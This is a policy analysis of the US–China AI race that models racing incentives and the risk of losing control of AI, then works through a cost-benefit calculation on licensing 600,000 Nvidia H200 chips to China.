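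Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar result using their own payoffs. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, mutual restraint brings each side 3 and racing alone brings 4, so each is tempted to race. Because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage, they cut the 4 to 3. Racing alone then brings the same as mutual restraint, so any smaller cut would have left the temptation in place. Their case is stronger than this, because they subtract the risk of catastrophe only when both sides race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI.

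#### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose the home state puts the chance of losing control at 30%, but its rival puts it at 10%. The rival's estimate places it in the middle column, so it starts racing. The home state's estimate places it in the last column, where it must now choose between −7 and −9, so it joins a race that it considers disastrous. Rendall and colleagues mention this problem, known as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides what happens to everyone.

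Joining makes sense only if a second programme adds little danger. In the last column, joining gives the home state an expected share of the prize worth 2. If a second programme adds more than 2 to the damage of 9, an increase of about 22%, the home state does better to stay out even after the rival has started. Conitzer thinks the damage from two programmes probably adds up only partly. But two hurried programmes also give researchers less time to make either one safe, so the increase could easily exceed 22%. An official who argues that "they will do it anyway" should have to show that the increase would be smaller than that.

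Real states also do not face a single, clear-cut decision. Conitzer notes that governments could make the choice sharper by agreeing on a clear red line. Without one, each side can go a little further and still say that it has not started.

### What a race provokes

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races, it could lose, it could provoke a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. They also doubt that China is racing yet, because the two countries have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and that developers still give away many advanced models. However, a secret programme would leave few signs of a race, and Epoch AI sees hints in China's latest Five-Year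 Plan that its priorities are shifting.

If China is not racing, American preparations for a race could persuade it to start. In terms of the table, each American speech about permanent dominance makes Chinese leaders see a larger prize and think the United States is more likely to start first.

War becomes more likely partly because AI capability is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a government can only guess how good a rival's private models are, so both sides may expect to win. AI also leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is hard to imagine, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack might not work. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan's chip factories and disputed status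 also add to the danger.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent a race by having each state threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, which would reduce the expected gain from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that better algorithms will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, so the threat would work only temporarily. The threat could also lead to war if one side wrongly believed that the other was about to build superintelligence.

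A race makes losing control of AI more likely because it takes time and money away from safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion, that a comfortable lead would let a country stop and work on safety. That depends on the lead lasting while the country slows down. A seven-month lead that rivals can close by distilling or stealing the leader's models would not allow much of a pause, but a ninefold advantage in computing power might. This is why Parrack thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow its research.

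Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, because no state gains if its rival loses control of AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The payoff table supports this advice only in part. If a race is coming anyway, research that cuts the damage from 9 to 3 improves each side's result from −7 to −1. But if only the fear of losing control was holding the two sides back, the same research moves them from the last column to the middle one, and each side's result falls from 0 to −1. Both sides are better off racing than holding back only when the damage falls below 2. Until then, a government that shares safety methods has good reason to ask for inspections in return.

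## A worked decision on selling AI chips to a rival

Computing power is the part of America's AI lead that China would find hardest to copy, and American officials have argued for years about how much of it to sell. An official deciding on one chip sale needs all five conditions from the start of the procedure: usable power, harm that exceeds the American gain, a gain that lasts, too little time to respond, and a refusal that keeps the chips out of China.

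### How American policy changed

Until 2022, American export controls followed what officials called a sliding scale, which let China buy advanced technology as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. That September, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) abandoned this standard for advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". A sale that left the United States ahead was acceptable under the sliding scale, but if the aim is the largest possible lead, any sale that speeds up Chinese development harms American security, however far behind China remains.

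The Commerce Department imposed the first broad controls on AI chips a month later. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, then sold China the H800, which stayed within the limits until the department tightened them in October 2023. The Trump administration blocked sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 but reversed the decision that summer. It also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days.

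The largest reversal concerned the H200, a much stronger chip that was one generation behind Nvidia's best. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, had denied applications for these sales by default and now considers each one on its merits. In effect, the United States returned to a sliding scale for one class of chip.

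The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25 and then stopped, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

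Another rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

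None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects the January policy on the H200. So in December 2026 an exporter could still apply to sell H200s to China, while the bureau presumed it would refuse applications for more powerful chips.

### Amodei's case for withholding chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that nearly matched American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever.

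Amodei replied that if a new method achieves for $5 million what used to cost $10 million, a company will usually spend the $10 million anyway and get a better model, so efficient methods don't reduce the demand for chips. He also thought DeepSeek's achievement was in line with the usual fall in costs, since its model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older.

Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei thought they might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI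 can help build better AI, but he said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

A shortage of inputs can lengthen a time lead, though feedback alone does not, and chip controls are meant to create that shortage. So Amodei's case for controls can hold even if feedback is weak. But the time lead has not grown much so far. DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind in early 2025, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

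His two worlds also turned out less distinct than he expected. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in two ways, by counting chips and by estimating how much work they do. Both give the equivalent of about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The United States has about nine times as much computing power, but China has already passed the threshold of a million chips, so the official has to judge how much a change in that ratio matters.

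### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has commercial reasons to favour sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that the country should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler made a similar case for the government in January, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

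Supporters of sales expect them to keep China dependent on American chips. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite many of those programs to run on Huawei's, and until they do, Washington can threaten to cut off supplies. But a cutoff would stop only future shipments, and the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working. Washington has also changed its policy so often that Chinese buyers have good reason to prepare for another ban even while sales continue.

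A second argument is that Chinese sales pay for Nvidia's research. Better chips bring in more customers, and their money funds still better chips, so the seller's gain may compound as well as the buyer's. This mechanism is real, but the $2.4 billion from China was only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which Epoch Times' *輝達營收翻倍 H200晶片斷供中國* (2026) puts at $115.8 billion. In the previous quarter, Nvidia made a profit of $59.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). With that much profit, it can already afford any research it thinks worthwhile.

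The argument about Chinese chipmaking is stronger, because an order matters more to a small producer than to a large one. If Chinese companies buy H200s, Huawei doesn't get the revenue or the production experience from those orders. Suppose Huawei has made a million AI chips and its cost per chip falls 20% each time its total output doubles. Filling orders for another 600,000 would cut that cost by about 14%, whereas losing the same orders would barely affect Nvidia's.

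For now, though, Huawei could not fill those orders. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, limits Huawei's production. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030. Beijing can also limit H200 imports, reserving enough demand to keep Huawei's factories busy and letting in American chips only to fill the gap. The sales would then help Chinese AI developers without slowing Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's restrictions in 2026 suggest that it is doing something like this.

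### What China can get without a licence

Smuggling is already a large source of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's total and roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing power.

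Amodei wrote that smugglers could hide the purchase of tens of thousands of chips, but that a million might be physically difficult to move. Epoch's median is well above tens of thousands and its upper limit is above a million, but smuggling has still not given China anything close to parity.

Trade records offer separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also partly reflect how countries record trade. A server shipped from Malaysia to China through a third country may appear as a Malaysian product in China's figures and as an export to the third country in Malaysia's.

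Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Huang told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, and Huang promised to keep investigating it. Nvidia has also developed software to help detect smuggled chips.

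Chinese developers can also rent American chips that stay abroad. At the same hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of such rentals in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule should make this harder. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If the bureau enforces the rule, refusing to sell chips will deny China more computing power than it did a year ago.

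### What 600,000 H200s would be worth

Suppose the official has to decide whether to license 600,000 H200s, the number reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. That is 12 times as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025.

The chips would provide usable power. The January rule forbids military use, but if a company such as ByteDance moves its work onto H200s, it frees older chips that someone else can use for military research. This is the same effect as in Gowa's argument about grain. Washington would have little time to respond, because the chips can start work soon after delivery and it cannot take them back, only stop the next shipment.

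The remaining conditions need numbers. The table lists the inputs, and several of the most important are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of one H200 | 1 H100-equivalent | Same peak speed as an H100 |
| China's present total | 2.7 million H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk |
| Share of the chips that China would replace after a refusal | 30% | Assumption |
| American time lead without the sale | 7 months, staying constant | Epoch AI's average since 2023 |
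| Period | 18 months | Assumption |
| Effect of computing power on research speed, weak feedback | Square root | Based on Parrack |
| Effect of computing power on research speed, strong feedback | Proportional | Assumption |
| Price of an H200 | $30,000 | Assumption |
| Nvidia's profit | 62% of revenue | ifeng, second-quarter results |
| Nvidia's research spending | 8% of revenue | Assumption |

ChinaTalk measures H100-equivalents by peak speed. An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100, so this measure understates how useful the H200 is for running finished models.

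China's total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the 3% from smuggling gives about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's higher figure also includes Western chips that Chinese companies rent.

#### The Chinese gain

The sale would raise China's total from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, 18% of it H200s. If the sale were refused, China would replace 30% of the 600,000 H200s from other sources, perhaps with about 150,000 more smuggled chips and 30,000 more from Huawei, and end up with 2.88 million. The sale would therefore leave China with about 15% more computing power than a refusal would.

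If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack assumes, 15% more computing power makes Chinese research 7% faster, and over 18 months China gains about 1.3 months on the United States. This estimate assumes that Chinese companies use the same share of their new chips for research as of their old ones. It may overstate the gain, because a follower that advances partly by distillation depends less on its own research.

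If feedback is strong, AI systems do most of the research, and they run on chips. More chips then mean more researchers as well as more experiments, so the second version assumes research speed rises in proportion to computing power. China's research becomes about 15% faster, and China gains 2.6 months.

Those months also matter more when feedback is strong. In the simple growth model, the sale cuts the ratio of American to Chinese capability after 18 months from 1.44 to 1.34 when *φ* is 0.5, and from 4.7 to 3.0 when *φ* is 1.5.

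#### The American gain

At $30,000 each, the chips would bring Nvidia $18 billion in revenue and about $11.2 billion in profit. If Nvidia still spent the same 8% of revenue on research, it would spend about $1.4 billion more. Its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate is $463 billion, so the sale would raise a year's research spending by about 4%. If speed again rises with the square root of resources, Nvidia's chip research would be 2% faster for a year, gaining about a week.

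That week partly offsets the months China gains, since American developers would be the first to use the better chips. But chips are only one source of progress in AI, and Nvidia may well do no extra research. The calculation below therefore includes only the profit.

#### Comparing the two

To compare $11.2 billion with a loss of months, the official has to put a dollar value on the lead. Suppose that a strategic defeat would cost the United States $10 trillion, about a third of its annual output, and that the risk of defeat rises by the same amount with each month of lead lost. With weak feedback, the sale shortens the seven-month lead by 1.3 months. It does more harm than good if losing the whole lead would raise the chance of defeat by more than about 0.6 percentage points. With strong feedback, the threshold is about 0.3 points.

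These thresholds are low, so an official who believes the lead protects the country from a disaster on that scale will probably refuse the sale. An official who thinks nuclear deterrence would still work, and nobody could win a war with a seven-month lead, may judge the risk to be below both thresholds and approve it. For a loss of $1 trillion, the thresholds are ten times as high.

### Which input changes the verdict

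For the next table, assume that losing the whole lead adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion loss if feedback is weak, and 2 points if it is strong. No study supports either figure. Harms and gains are in billions of dollars.

| What changes | Harm, weak feedback | Harm, strong feedback | American gain | Verdict, weak feedback | Verdict, strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
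| Nothing | 3.6 | 75 | 11.2 | Approve | Refuse |
| China can replace none of the chips | 5.4 | 114 | 11.2 | Approve | Refuse |
| China can replace 80% of the chips | 1.0 | 19 | 11.2 | Approve | Refuse |
| China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, not 2.7 million | 5.2 | 109 | 11.2 | Approve | Refuse |
| Nvidia can earn 80% of the profit elsewhere | 3.6 | 75 | 2.2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| The two risk estimates trade places | 36 | 7.5 | 11.2 | Refuse | Approve |

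Both verdicts reverse in the last row. Stronger feedback alone doubles the harm, because China gains twice as many months. The rest of the difference between $3.6 billion and $75 billion comes from assuming that each month is ten times as dangerous. Two officials who agree about how fast AI will improve can therefore still disagree about the sale. More research on *φ* will not settle their argument unless it also changes their view of what a lead can do.

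With weak feedback, refusal becomes the better choice once Nvidia can earn about two thirds of the profit from other customers. That is plausible for a company whose revenue doubled in a year, although other buyers may want a discount on an older chip. If those buyers are American AI developers, refusal also adds to the American lead. The bureau's condition about factory capacity is supposed to prevent sales that take chips from American customers, but it also makes it more likely that Nvidia couldn't easily sell the approved chips elsewhere.

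If Beijing's restrictions let in only 100,000 of the 600,000 chips, Nvidia's profit would fall to a sixth, and the harm would fall by nearly the same proportion. The verdict would be the same, but the decision would matter much less.

The calculation also averages over all Chinese developers, and one of them might gain much more. Washington has approved up to 100,000 H200s for each buyer. Suppose the leading Chinese developer has the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and could not get the chips in a licensed shipment of 100,000 any other way. The shipment would raise its computing power by a third. Over 18 months, it would gain 2.8 months with weak feedback and six with strong feedback, which is most of the American lead. Officials may therefore do better to limit each developer's chips than to argue over the national total.

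The official could first license a batch of 60,000 chips, which would risk about a tenth of the harm of selling all 600,000. If reports of smuggling then declined, that would be evidence that refusal had been pushing buyers to smugglers, and the official could revise the 30% before deciding on the next batch. Each batch may look too small to refuse, so the official should set the total in advance.

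### Errors to watch for

An estimate can count the same gain or harm twice. A 25% fee on $18 billion of chips is $4.5 billion. If Nvidia pays the fee out of the purchase price, the $11.2 billion of profit already includes it, and adding it again overstates the American gain by 40%. As for the harm, Chinese developers could use their extra 15% of computing power for larger training runs instead of research. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, the larger runs would gain them about 1.5 months. Adding this to the 1.3 months from faster research would roughly double the estimated harm, but it would count the same chips twice, because a chip that is training a model cannot run experiments at the same time.

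The official should count as replacement only the extra chips that Huawei would make because of a refusal. If the official leaves out replacement, the Chinese gain with weak feedback rises from 1.3 months to 1.9. Opponents of controls can make the opposite mistake by counting all of Huawei's output. Feith, who supports controls, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The upper figure equals roughly 400,000 H100s. Subtracting it from 600,000 would suggest that refusal denies China only 200,000 chips, but Huawei would make nearly all of its chips whether or not the sale went ahead.

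It is a mistake to treat a constant time lead as a growing one. With *φ* at 1.5, a constant lead of seven months looks like a capability gap of 1.7 today and 4.7 after 18 months. China is still seven months behind, so an official can't infer from the wider gap that refusing the sale has lengthened the lead, or that the United States is pulling away and can safely sell. The sale shortens the lead only while the H200s make up a significant part of China's computing power. That effect fades as newer chips replace them, but China keeps the months it has already gained unless the United States speeds up.

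*Assuming that the rival does not respond.* A refusal could persuade Beijing to spend more on its own chipmakers. If that added 100,000 H100-equivalents a year once memory was no longer scarce, the extra output would match the 420,000 denied by the refusal within about four years. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. A refusal could also make conflict more likely. Raising the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points would have an expected cost of $10 billion, nearly as much as the lost profit. With strong feedback, refusing avoids $75 billion of harm and gives up $11.2 billion, so it remains the better choice unless it raises the chance of such a loss by more than about 0.6 points. Beijing would respond to an approval too, since it answered the last approval by holding most of the chips at the border.
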